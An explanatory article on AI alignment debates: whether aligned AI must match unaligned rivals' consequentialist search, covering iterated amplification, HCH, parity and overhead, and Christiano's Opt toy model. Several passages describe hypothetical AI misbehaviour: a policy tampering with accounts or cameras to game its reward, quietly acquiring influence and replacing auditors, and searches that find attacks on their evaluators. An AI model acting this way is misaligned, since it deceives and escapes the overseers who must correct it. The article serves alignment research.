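# Whether keeping pace with unaligned AI forces aligned AI to use the same consequentialist search

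## The question, and what is meant by search, parity and oversight

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Some AI systems become capable by trying a very large number of possibilities and keeping whatever scores best, and this kind of search can find a solution that scores well but does harm. A developer who does not care about the harm can let the search run anyway. Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether a developer who does care must run the same search to keep up, and so take on the same danger.

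Suppose two firms make bicycle lamps, and each asks an AI system for a plan to win the market. The careless firm's system generates ten million plans and predicts the market share each would bring, and the firm carries out the one with the highest prediction. The careful firm has the same computers, but its managers want a plan they would still accept if they fully understood it. That rules out bribes, sabotage of the rival's deliveries, and tricks that nobody has yet thought to forbid. The managers can read perhaps twenty plans a week. If they limit the system to familiar kinds of plan, they may miss the best one. If they carry out the top plan without reading it, they are choosing the same way as the careless firm, even though their intentions are better.

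### Search by outcomes

Both firms use consequentialist search, which means generating many candidate plans, policies or programs and choosing among them by their predicted or measured outcomes. In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, describes the core idea as a system doing X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers.

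In alignment research, "consequentialist" describes choosing an action by its expected results, whatever the chooser values. In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Someone who believes strictly in moral duty still makes a consequentialist choice in the alignment sense when they check a timetable and take the train that arrives first. A chess program, which has no morals, does the same when it looks twenty moves ahead to choose a move.

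Searching over chess moves is safe because the rules fix what can be a candidate, so the worst the program can do is play a bad move. Open-ended search is consequentialist search over a space so wide that nobody has inspected the kinds of solution it may return, as with the lamp plans. In Arbital's example of a chain that crosses domains, a good chess move wins a game, which helps win a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which is used to fetch milk from the supermarket. A planner that can follow such chains can also find routes through domains its makers never considered. Forbidding a specific bad route may not help much, because the next best route is often a similar one that nobody forbade.

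### Where the search happens

Search can enter an AI system in three places, and a developer who removes it from one has not removed it from the others.

The earliest search happens during training. A neural network is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers pick a score, and an algorithm (usually gradient descent) repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve it. Each setting of the weights along the way is a candidate program, and the final one is kept because it scored well. A network that learns the video game Pong this way may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves; it may just repeat whatever won before. Arbital's term for such cases is pseudoconsequentialism. The largest example is natural selection, which produced spiders' webs that look designed to catch prey even though no mind planned them.

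How far training counts as search by outcomes depends on how developers score the network. Rewarding it for winning games selects for effects, while rewarding it for predicting the next word of human-written text selects for accuracy, regardless of the text's later effects on the world.

Search can also happen while a finished system is in use. A chess program examines a tree of moves and replies before it plays. A coding system can write a thousand versions of a program, run each against a set of tests and return one that passes. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combined this kind of search with training. Its network suggested promising moves, a tree search looked ahead along them and picked one, and training then taught the network to predict what the search had picked.

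Search is hardest to see when a network has learned to plan inside its own weights without anyone programming it to. If planning helps to get a high score, training may produce weights that plan, much as natural selection, a process that involves no reasoning, eventually produced humans who reason by strongly favoring reproduction. Humans do not aim to reproduce as much as possible, as their use of birth control shows. A planner produced by training could likewise have goals that agree with its score during training but diverge from it later.

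Developers write the search code that runs when a system is used, so they can limit it. They have much less control over planning that has formed inside a network, and a network may contain such planning even with no search code around it. Training a system to imitate people does not obviously avoid this because, as Arbital points out, an AI that imitates a person who plans must represent the planning somewhere.

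### Aligned systems, parity and overhead

Most of this dispute uses the definition of alignment from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns only motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned but mistaken if the employer prefers oranges.

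Christiano's definition of alignment also allows for some larger mistakes. An aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Similarly, a well-meaning assistant can run a vast search, fail to notice what is wrong with the winning plan, and pass it on, and still count as aligned. The careful firm therefore needs both a well-meaning system and some way of knowing what the system's search has found.

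Parity means that an aligned system is nearly as effective as the unaligned systems others could build, while using nearly the same resources. Overhead is the extra compute or time the aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. If an aligned system takes ten hours to find a plan as good as the one an unaligned system finds in one hour, the overhead is a tenfold slowdown.

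Researchers disagree about how much overhead a developer can bear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing pessimist about alignment, wrote in 2018 that the slowdown from a workable scheme would have to be closer to 20 to 1 than to a million to 1. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the effort. A reader of Christiano's work took the target to be at least 90 per cent of the efficiency of competing unaligned systems, on any objective. Christiano's ideal is for the share of resources spent on alignment to shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. These numbers are judgements about how fierce competition will be, and nobody derived them from a model of it.

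### Overseers and amplification

An overseer is the person, AI or combination of both that judges a system's actions and supplies its training signal. In the careful firm, the overseers are the managers who read plans. They cannot rate a plan they do not understand, and a system trained on their ratings will learn to produce plans that look good to them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way round this, iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard problem out of answers to easier ones. The scheme alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of a model. In distillation, a new model learns to give the same answers quickly and without the helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact notation for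 the simplest version: Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and training repeatedly pushes M to imitate Amp(M). Written as a sequence of models, as in the critical post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the human and A[0] is a simple starting model.

Suppose the careful firm is deciding whether to cut the price of a lamp from £10 to £9. The starting model is too weak to answer the question, so a manager splits it up. One copy of the model looks up current sales, which are 1,000 lamps a month. Another finds that each lamp costs £6 to make. A third estimates that sales at £9 would reach 1,400 if the rival kept its price and 1,100 if the rival cut its own. A fourth reports that the rival has matched every price cut for three years. The manager calculates that profit is now £4,000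 a month, and that the cut would raise it to £4,200 if the rival kept its price but lower it to £3,300 if the rival followed. The rival would probably follow, so the answer is no.

Distillation then trains a new model on many question-and-answer pairs like this one, until it can answer immediately whether a price cut is wise. In the next round, the manager works with copies of the new model and can take on a larger question, such as which of forty products to discount and in which towns. Each part of that question is about as big as the entire earlier question.

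The new model should be stronger than the old one but weaker than the manager and all the helpers combined, so that those who check it remain more capable than it is. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes this as two steps forward and one step back. Thorough checking takes a lot of resources, so the amplified overseer thoroughly checks only a random sample of decisions and heavily punishes any attempt at subversion it finds.

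Zhu also corrects the common view that distillation is only imitation. Christiano's fuller proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that the overseer rates highly. Every round of the scheme therefore includes a search over weights, with the overseer providing the score. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no rule determines whether the price cut was wise, so the manager's assembled judgement has to serve instead. Christiano and colleagues write that their method closely resembles expert iteration, the family of techniques behind the strongest Go programs, except that it uses no external reward. They tested it on algorithmic problems and found that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently. This is encouraging about the mechanics but leaves open how well the method would do on questions like the price of a lamp.

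If amplification were repeated forever and distillation lost nothing, the result would approach HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody can build this, but researchers use it to ask what amplification could achieve at best. Zhu describes it as an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and answers up. He also describes a stronger variant in which the people can write to each other and to a shared memory, so that knowledge accumulates. He warns against treating either version as a description of the trained models, whose inner workings need not resemble a tree of consultations.

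Zhu observes that HCH could play Go by an exponential tree search. Splitting a question into parts can thus amount to brute-force search, and a large enough HCH could work through all ten million lamp plans. It is much less clear whether HCH could identify which plans were safe to carry out.

### How the dispute arose

By 2017 Christiano was aiming for AI that is both aligned and competitive with anything a less careful developer could make. He liked to reason from an "unaligned benchmark", a specified and possibly unsafe design whose performance a safe design would have to match.

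In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) doubted that amplification could deliver both capability and alignment. He argued that a system made of good agents need not be good. If thousands of modest agents together produce something that none of them understands, they are in effect operating a machine by hand, and their good intentions do not affect what the machine does. Christiano agreed that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned optimisation, but his goal was to add capability without letting that happen.

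People sometimes solve a problem by a flash of insight that no one can break into steps. In the discussion beneath the post, Christiano suggested that amplification could replace that insight with a brute-force search for solutions. He conceded that a search that powerful might also find an attack on whatever process evaluates the solutions. The approach would then depend on making the evaluator secure. A reader objected that brute force seemed to give up on matching rivals' speed. Christiano answered that the amplified process need not be fast, because its results are used to train a model that is.

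Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a different difficulty the same year. A translator's skill is built through years of practice, and perhaps the translator can only use it when shown the whole sentence. An overseer made up of people who each see a small fragment would lose that skill. Christiano credited Dai with a tight impossibility argument and replied that the system would have to learn such skills afresh from data. Dai had also doubted, more generally, that an AI could be aligned without some disadvantage, since an AI that has to serve complicated human values is more complex to design, maintain and secure than one that maximises something simple.

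Three positions have come out of these exchanges. The most pessimistic is that an aligned system must search as widely and as hard as its unaligned rivals or fall behind them, and that searching this way brings the same dangers. Christiano hopes that an overseer can safely guide the same search, provided it knows at least as much as any simpler computation it oversees, a property he named ascription universality. The third position is that parity does not require matching the search, because learned knowledge, imitation of people and splitting up problems may supply enough of the capability. The last two positions are compatible, and an overseer's job is easier when there is less search to oversee.

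## The argument that an aligned system must search as hard as its rivals

The numbered steps below set out the pessimistic argument, which depends on several claims about hard tasks, competitors and where capability comes from.

1. The most valuable tasks have solutions that nobody can write down in advance.
2. Open-ended search finds such solutions.
3. Some developers will use open-ended search whether or not it is safe.
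4. No other source of capability matches it.
5. An aligned system that falls well short of its unaligned rivals will lose out to them.
6. Therefore an aligned system must search as hard as its rivals do.

Pessimists add that searching this hard brings the same dangers, which is a separate claim.

Different people defend different steps of the argument. Barnett and Gillen (2024) defend the claims about hard tasks and search in detail in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but wrote in their own names. Yudkowsky holds similar views. Christiano accepts much of what they say about search and is also a leading advocate of the claims about reckless rivals and about what happens to a system that falls behind. The claim that nothing else matches search comes mostly from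 people close to MIRI and has the least argument behind it.

### Why hard tasks seem to need search

Barnett and Gillen consider AI that could cure cancer or carry out something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They call a task hard if very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, if the work presents new and varied obstacles, and if people can specify the task only by its result. Someone who asks a baker for a cake without giving instructions has specified only a result. Similarly, doctors can describe the result they want from a cancer cure, which is to remove every cancer cell and leave the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can list the steps.

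The obstacles are also hard to list. In one of the paper's examples, the designer of a fusion rocket has to test a supplier's steel and may then have to renegotiate or find another supplier. An AI cannot memorise a response to every such surprise, so to handle them it must work out new strategies as it goes.

Part of this argument is that preparing every response in advance takes far more computation than working out responses as obstacles appear. Suppose a project has ten stages, any of forty obstacles can turn up at each stage, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. To store every response in advance, a developer would have to prepare for 40^10 histories, or about ten million billion. A system that waits to see each obstacle has to solve only ten problems. Stored responses also fail when an obstacle is of a kind nobody thought of, whereas a system that represents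 its goal can look for another way to reach it.

Barnett and Gillen also give a formal definition of a consequentialist goal. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the state of the world some time later, and *g* whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, the vertical bar means "given", and ε is a small number. In words, once you know how the world turned out, finding out what the AI did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A lamp firm that cares only about market share has a goal like this, because a 30 per cent share counts the same with or without bribery. The rule "never pay a bribe" works the other way round. Once you know what the firm did, its later market share tells you nothing more about whether it kept the rule. Many goals combine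 the two, as chess combines the rules about legal moves with the aim of checkmate.

The paper argues that simple rules fail to make a system safe when it is searching hard for a way to reach a result. For example, a system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better rule would be "do not manipulate this person", but the natural way to define manipulation is by its effects, such as whether the person's beliefs became less accurate. The system then has to predict consequences to obey the rule.

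The paper claims only that a capable AI will be approximately consequentialist, much as a walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from being knocked over. It does not claim that the AI must pursue results by any means necessary, and it says that an AI can safely do easier work, such as writing fairly simple code. It also concludes only that the AI will behave as if it chooses actions for their results. An AI that considers three ways round an obstacle fits that description as well as one that considers three million. The paper therefore gives good reason to think that hard tasks need some consequentialist search, but it does not establish how much.

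In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed what happens as optimisation increases, in comments on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, about aligning models that already outperform people at narrow tasks. He pointed out that a process optimising without limit for noughts and crosses soon reaches perfect play and stops improving. In his view, real-world problems have no such ceiling short of extreme superintelligence, so the optimisation keeps producing something more capable until it kills the people running it. He was less sure about Go as a pure game. He thought some ways of training a Go player would produce a dangerous optimiser, while others might just produce arbitrarily good Go. His argument concerns the limit of unbounded optimisation, and a developer who wants a particular cure or product may be able to stop well before that.

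Despite his optimism, Christiano called a similar argument from MIRI mostly right. He wrote that people use something vaguely consequentialist on hard problems of every kind, if only to decide what to think about next. He also accepted that a system built only to predict intelligent agents would not avoid consequentialism. He hoped that developers could train a simple model to control computing machinery to solve hard problems, and he granted that the result would be consequentialist because training would have optimised its behaviour for a desired outcome. He disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do next, and wanted them to start by aligning existing training methods.

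### How much agency a task needs

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth describes a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans fail, and most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring resources harm people, since human values are complicated and a plan can be effective without respecting them.

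All this is true of the list before any AI acts on it, so an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) could give its user a dangerous plan without having ambitions of its own. The user could read each plan before carrying it out, but might not recognise a harmful one, and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one.

Richard Ngo, who had debated these questions with Yudkowsky, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. With "beat a grandmaster at chess", the argument fails, because chess programs search and evaluate without seizing resources. With "take over the galaxy", Ngo was willing to suppose that it succeeds. He put four tasks between these two: writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and solving the alignment problem. The argument has the same structure for every task, so it cannot by itself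 show where the danger starts.

Someone in the same discussion suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a large company are both hard, but the proof is self-contained while the company involves the world at every step. This seems a sensible way to order tasks, though it still leaves open how hard or how entangled with the world a task must be before it becomes dangerous.

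Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do these tasks better, but he denied that a system had to be highly agentic to do them very well. He therefore doubted that selecting for very good performance would necessarily produce highly agentic systems. He used "agency" to mean roughly being relatively good at the kind of task involved in taking over the world. Evolution selected humans strongly for this and hardly at all for abstract mathematics, so a machine might surpass people at intellectual work while being much less agentic than they are. He accepted that a sufficiently general system could take over the world even if that was not its main strength. He placed his hope in the first systems able to do some decisive task, such as solving alignment.

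Another commenter thought that a system able to do hard tasks was close to being dangerous. A trading program might make a billion dollars by playing the stock market well. A company building a real product in a crowded industry must outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued for an even tighter connection, in which succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are two descriptions of the same fact. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, and he regards this steering as a kind of wanting. He expects an AI that succeeds at long tasks to show more of it. A critic predicted in reply that AI would write whole novels, with foreshadowing, without having goals that carried over from one situation to another. The two claims are partly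 compatible, because an AI can steer a novel towards its ending without trying to steer anything else. A pessimist needs to show that an AI that steers within a task will also try to steer things outside it.

Ngo's reply is strongest when a task only has to be done well enough. A cure for cancer is valuable even if a more agentic system would have found it a year sooner. The reply is weaker when two firms sell to the same customers, because a small advantage may decide which one survives, and Ngo has already granted that more agentic systems do better.

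### Rivals, and what happens to those who fall behind

Christiano expects that, by default, the most efficient AI systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. A country that held back its AI industry for safety could be overtaken by a less careful country. Barnett and Gillen also note that many wealthy companies and governments want powerful AI, and say they know of no way to survive a careless developer's mistake without an AI that is both powerful and safe.

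*Paul's research agenda FAQ* illustrates the stakes with two countries in an arms race. Both understand the danger, but neither wants to limit the power of its AI. In the hopeful version, both build AI that stays under human control, and it helps them negotiate a treaty. In the darker version, they go to war, and the country with the more powerful AI wins and sets up a world government. People at least remain in charge, which the author considers better than extinction. If only one country had used a safe method, and that method had made its AI much weaker, the other country's AI would presumably have won the war.

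An aligned system that is somewhat slower than its rivals could still survive if regulation also held them back. Christiano expects society to be able and willing to accept some disadvantage for the sake of alignment, but the larger the disadvantage, the harder it is for governments and companies to agree that everyone will accept it. People also disagree about how much slowdown developers could tolerate.

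Christiano also favors aiming for full parity because researchers can easily see that an alignment method that forbids some technique won't be competitive everywhere, but they will struggle to estimate how far behind it will fall. Aiming for parity guards against wishful guesses. This is good advice for researchers, but it isn't evidence that a system slightly short of parity would fail. A commenter on Christiano's account of these standards doubted that they were necessary for a good outcome, and worried that researchers could spend years on them without meeting them or proving them impossible.

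Some of the people most worried about search are less committed to the claim that an aligned system must compete with its rivals in every area. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, and that MIRI would more readily settle for less. Yudkowsky told Cotra that he would like an AI that is better than people at engineering but worse than them at modelling and manipulating people, if that is possible. Such an AI might complete one decisive project without matching its rivals at everything.

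The remaining claim is that no other source of capability matches search. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, considered having people do the planning and use AI only as a tool. She saw two reasons to expect this to be weaker. It might take a great deal of human labour, and people are likely to plan less well than a superintelligent AI would. Barnett and Gillen add that a long scientific project requires the AI to learn facts and skills that nobody had when the project started, and that the work becomes far less efficient if people have to direct this learning.

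These are good arguments against keeping people in charge of every step, but they don't address other sources of capability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, discussing Taylor's analysis, doubted that the first AI systems able to act decisively would use fully general planning. He expected them to plan within particular domains, as does AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which predicts the results of moves but has no concept of consequences in the physical world. He also warned that some domains could be broad enough for misbehaviour within them to do serious harm. Experiments that vary the amount of search can test the disputed claim, whereas a toy model built around an all-purpose optimiser called Opt assumes that the claim is true.

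### What exactly must be matched

Taylor's list of the intuitions behind each side's research includes one, number 13, that explains much of Christiano's strategy. The intuition is that if an unaligned AI is competent for some reason, researchers should either build an aligned AI that is competent for the same reason or find a fundamental obstacle to doing so. For example, if the unaligned AI works because gradient descent finds weights that score well on a proxy for competence, the aligned one should work because gradient descent finds weights that score well on a proxy for competence and alignment together.

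The reasoning is that safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a more powerful kind of AI than everyone else and do better to borrow what already works. Finding a fundamental obstacle to this would also be useful, because it could help persuade others that they need to coordinate. Taylor objected that it is probably far easier to find one good AI system than a way of turning any unaligned system into an equally good aligned one. Wei Dai doubted that researchers would find a neat obstacle. He wrote that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, but will probably take more time and money to build, for many untidy reasons.

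Number 10 on Taylor's list shows what copying X would require when X is a search for good reasoners. People can score answers to some tasks with less than about two weeks' work. Simple rules of reasoning also seem to carry over to tasks that people can't score this way, as when scientists make predictions about distant galaxies that nobody can check directly. A developer could use brute force to find an AI that follows such rules, searching for programs that do well on small tasks and hoping that they will also do well on large ones. The resulting AI might reason very well and have goals of its own.

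The lamp firms would face this problem if they wanted a plan for the next twenty years. They could test planners on last month's sales, but they could not wait twenty years to score the long plan. The careless firm could pick whichever planner did best on the monthly tests and trust it with the long plan. The careful firm would need some other reason to believe that its planner would reason equally well about the distant future and still pursue the managers' goals. Taylor thought this intuition especially important and reported that Christiano mostly shared it.

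Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. For each powerful AI technique, he wanted an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. At the time he was working on two forms of reinforcement learning. In the model-free form, a system learns which actions earn high scores without learning to predict their effects. In the other form, used in AlphaZero, the system also looks ahead. He said for the moment he was not trying to compete with other kinds of AI.

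Dai questioned this limit in the discussion that followed. A strong agent trained by reinforcement learning will presumably learn to run arbitrary computations, either in its own network or on an attached computer. It could then emulate any other kind of AI, or turn itself into one. Competing with that agent therefore means, in one natural sense, competing with every kind of AI. Dai saw no clear boundary between thinking the agent has learned to do and an AI technique it is emulating.

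Christiano answered that he wanted to match the training algorithm, not every method that a trained agent later adopts. He granted that matching reinforcement learning requires some optimisation, and that the difficulty is doing it without introducing misalignment. But an agent might also decide to build another AI, or to found an organisation whose mission nobody can ever change. Those choices could be dangerous, but they would also be dangerous if a person made them. He was not trying to solve problems that would also arise if a trustworthy human, or a large group of humans, took the AI's place.

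Suppose the careless firm trains a planner, and the planner discovers it gets better results by writing out ten million plans and scoring them all. If this search counts as part of what the training produced, the careful firm has to match it. If it counts as a tool the planner adopted later, Christiano's research target does not include it. The careless firm has the better plan in both cases. Alignment researchers can use Christiano's distinction to decide which problems to work on, but it doesn't determine which firm wins the market.

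His position still has some merit. If the careful firm's planner is equally able, it can also discover the wide search, and it will at least try to use it safely. An unaligned AI that built a stronger successor would face a similar problem, because it would want the successor to serve its own goals. But if Dai is right that simple goals are easier to secure than complicated human ones, the unaligned AI has an advantage each time either side builds a successor. Dai also pointed out that even if researchers succeeded with today's reinforcement learning, they would need new aligned designs whenever unaligned ones improved.

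Dai also objected to the limit because a competitor could use iterated amplification itself but divide tasks into larger pieces, keeping skills that the safer version loses. He argued that an aligned system should be competitive with such minor variations on its own design. Christiano replied that learning from people in larger pieces raises its own problems, which researchers have to solve case by case, and that he was competing with a particular set of techniques. His position is consistent, but it means that he could meet his goal and an aligned developer could still fall behind its rivals.

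### Same algorithm, same amount of search or same quality of result

The conclusion that an aligned system must search "as hard" as its rivals can mean that it must use the same algorithm, that it must consider as many candidates using any algorithm, or only that it must produce results of the same quality.

If the careful lamp firm used the same algorithm as the careless firm, it would generate and select plans the same way and change only how it scores them. Taylor's "reason X" and Christiano's aligned counterparts require something close to this, because copying a successful method is a dependable way to match its performance when nobody knows which other methods would do as well. But none of the numbered premises implies that an aligned system has to work this way.

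The premise about losing out to rivals concerns results and the time and money they take. Customers care about the lamp and its price, not how many plans the firm considered. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* distinguishes training competitiveness, which is about how costly a system is to train compared with its rivals, from performance competitiveness, which is about how capable the finished system is. If a careful firm has to train its system for ten times as long to find an equally good plan, it matches its rival's performance but may still arrive too late. The premises therefore support requiring an aligned system to match the quality of its rivals' results for similar time and money.

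A pessimist who concludes that an aligned system must search as much as its rivals has to assume that nothing else can substitute for search. Suppose the values of randomly generated plans follow a bell curve, and a firm can predict each value perfectly. On average, the best of ten million plans will be about 5.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 better. Now suppose the careful firm's system has learned enough about selling lamps to make its typical plan two standard deviations better. Its best plan out of a thousand will then be about 5.2 standard deviations above the original average, almost as good as its rival's best out of ten million, with a ten-thousandth of the search.

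But the rival may be able to learn the same things and then search through ten million of the improved plans, which would take it to about 7.3. If rivals can copy every other advantage, the developer that searches more will stay ahead. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the market. It may decide a contest between two nearly identical firms but make little difference if a plan at 5.2 already captures most of the customers. The returns to search also shrink in this example, since going from ten million plans to a hundred billion would add only about another 1.5 standard deviations. The premises therefore support matching a rival's search only where rivals can copy everything else and the extra quality still decides who wins.

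An aligned system that matched its rivals' results without matching their search would not automatically be safe. If Wentworth is right that most effective plans are harmful, a plan found with less search could be as harmful as one found by brute force. Yudkowsky has similarly said that AI that does alignment research better than people would be dangerous because of the power of the work it does. But Wentworth's claim is about most effective plans, not all of them, and a system that draws on what people already know about acceptable plans does not choose among them at random. Yudkowsky's remark about Go also allows for two training methods that produce equally strong players, only one of which is dangerous.

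## A toy model in which no system can compete without the search

It is hard to find out in the real world whether any other source of capability matches search. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano (2019) described an imaginary world in which no other source does, and asked whether anyone there could still build an aligned AI.

### A box that finds the best string

The imaginary world contains a magic box called Opt. A user gives it a program U, which takes any string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a score. Opt returns the string with the highest score:

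Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}^n,

where argmax means "the x that gives the largest value". The whole search costs only n times as much as running U once. Someone without the box who tries every string has to run U 2^n times.

A lamp plan with 40 yes-or-no choices is a 40-bit string, and U could be a program that predicts the plan's market share. There are 2^40 plans, or about 1.1 trillion. If each prediction takes one second, a brute-force search of every plan takes about 35,000 years, while Opt takes 40 seconds. A forty-first choice adds one second to Opt's time and another 35,000 years to the brute-force search.

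No known machine can find the best string for every U. Opt would break most ciphers as easily as it plans a lamp launch, because a program can quickly check whether a proposed key works. Christiano chose the box because it is easier to analyse than modern machine learning but vaguely resembles it, especially when the strings are programs. Unlike Opt, which always returns the best string, real training can get stuck on a mediocre network.

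In the comments, Wei Dai checked with Christiano that a developer who wants to keep up with a rival using Opt must use Opt too, since in the worst case nobody can find the best string without the box except by something close to brute force. Christiano agreed. The model therefore assumes that no other source of capability matches search, so it is no evidence for that claim. It is useful for examining the pessimists' separate claim that searching this hard brings the same dangers, because every developer has the same box but can choose what to score.

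The firm would not need Opt if each choice in the lamp plan added a fixed amount to market share, whatever the other choices were. It could score one plan, change each choice in turn to see whether the score rose, and know the best plan after 41 predictions. Opt is indispensable only when the choices interact in ways that nobody understands.

### An unaligned AI in two calls

Christiano's unaligned benchmark for this world is simpler than the one he built around tree search. The developer collects data from many sensors, including a reward channel, which is a stream of numbers recording how well the AI is doing. Two calls to Opt do the rest:

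1. Find a program M that predicts the sensor data well. M is the AI's model of the world.
2. Find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

If m is the length of M in bits and p is the length of π, the total cost is

m × (cost of testing one world model) + p × (cost of one simulated run).

If each program has a million bits, the developer runs two million tests. The number of tests needed for brute force has about 300,000 digits.

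Suppose the careless lamp firm uses the sales figure in its accounting system as the reward channel. M learns to predict the figure that will appear in the accounts, because that is what the data contain. A policy can raise this figure by selling lamps or by altering the accounts. If M correctly predicts the effect of altering the accounts, and this raises the figure more than selling lamps does, Opt will return a policy that alters the accounts. Training by small adjustments might never find this trick, but Opt will find it if one of the strings contains it.

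The firm could make its accounts difficult to tamper with. Christiano thought that a policy with a long time horizon might then competently acquire influence to secure its reward. At the lamp firm, such a policy could sell lamps honestly for two years, become indispensable, and then arrange to replace the auditors.

### What an aligned version would need

Christiano wanted an AI that would acquire influence as effectively as an unaligned one, but use it to give people security and time to reflect, and keep responding to their instructions. He still hoped for an overhead that shrinks towards zero, and would accept at most a constant factor, such as always needing twice the resources.

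He proposed using Opt to find a different policy, π+, whose answers to questions would reflect "everything π knows". People could then ask π+ what to do. He hoped its answers would draw on all of that knowledge, including how to gain influence, and that π+ would understand human preferences well enough to accept correction. The careful firm's managers could ask whether next year's sales figure would come from selling lamps or from altering the accounts.

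This plan needs a scoring program that rewards good answers. It also needs an argument that a suitable π+ exists and is only slightly longer than π, because the compute Opt uses grows in proportion to the policy's length. Suppose π is a million bits long, and π+ needs 10,000 more to turn the same knowledge into answers. If a test run takes the same compute for both, the overhead is 1 per cent. If a ten-million-bit policy also needs only 10,000 extra bits, the overhead falls to 0.1 per cent, and it keeps falling as policies grow. If π+ must always be twice as long as π, the search takes twice as much compute at every size. Checking the answers may also slow down every test run.

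What a policy knows is hard to define. A lamp policy might raise prices on rainy days only because policies that do so score well, without storing any statement about rain and customers. Christiano roughly defined a policy's knowledge as whatever an ideal Bayesian, who updates perfectly on evidence, would believe after learning that π earns a high reward. Such a person might infer that people buy lamps more urgently when it rains. Christiano thought that writing the scoring program would probably require understanding this inference, and he did not have such a program. The property he wanted π+ to have is close to ascription universality.

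Two years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented a similar task as an open problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted camera pictures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the camera, and the prediction model has the information to reveal the tampering if someone can get it to answer honestly. They considered avoiding AIs that plan this way, but worried that someone would deploy them anyway if they proved very effective.

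### The cost of building overseers in stages

Iterated amplification fits this world badly as a way to train π+, though it seems an obvious choice. Each distillation would take a call to Opt. The developer cannot combine the whole sequence into one U, because the score for the fifth model, for example, depends on answers from the fourth, which does not exist until an earlier call has finished. If amplification takes 20 rounds and every model is as long as π, the developer must run 20 policy searches, while the careless rival runs one. If harder tasks need more rounds, the overhead has no fixed limit.

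In reply to Dai, Christiano suggested that this could be acceptable if the models doubled in length each round. Copies of an n/2-bit policy would oversee the search for an n-bit policy, copies of an n/4-bit policy would have overseen the search for the n/2-bit one, and so on. The total length is

n + n/2 + n/4 + n/8 + ... < 2n.

For a 40-bit policy, the sum is 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 and so on, which stays below 80. All the overseers together need no more compute than the final policy, provided that consulting many copies does not make the tests much slower. A twofold slowdown is well within the 20 to 1 ratio Yudkowsky mentioned, but it misses the target of 90 per cent efficiency.

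The total stays small only because each overseer is much shorter than the policy it oversees. If each overseer is a fraction r of that policy's length, the total is n/(1 − r). Overseers nine-tenths as long would bring the total to 10n. Overseers half as long bring it to only 2n, but they have more difficulty judging the policies they oversee. There are about a million 20-bit strings and 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, so the best of a million has to judge the best of a trillion, with help only from a human and extra copies of itself. Christiano thought a successful method would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

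Dai proposed first looking for any aligned design, even one that used Opt far more often than the benchmark. Failure at that easier task would be strong evidence that a competitive design was unattainable. Christiano would allow a slowdown that grew as a fixed power of n, but he wanted to keep some limit. Without one, he was unsure what would count as a solution, and he asked whether it would be fair to imitate a human and run the imitation fast.

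### Finding a failure and finding a policy that never fails

Opt can answer any question of the form "is there a string such that...?", as long as a program can quickly check a proposed string. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. Suppose 40 bits describe a situation that the lamp planner might face, and U gives a situation 1 point if the planner pays a bribe in it and 0 otherwise. One call to Opt either finds a situation that leads to a bribe or shows that none exists, using as much computation as 40 checks.

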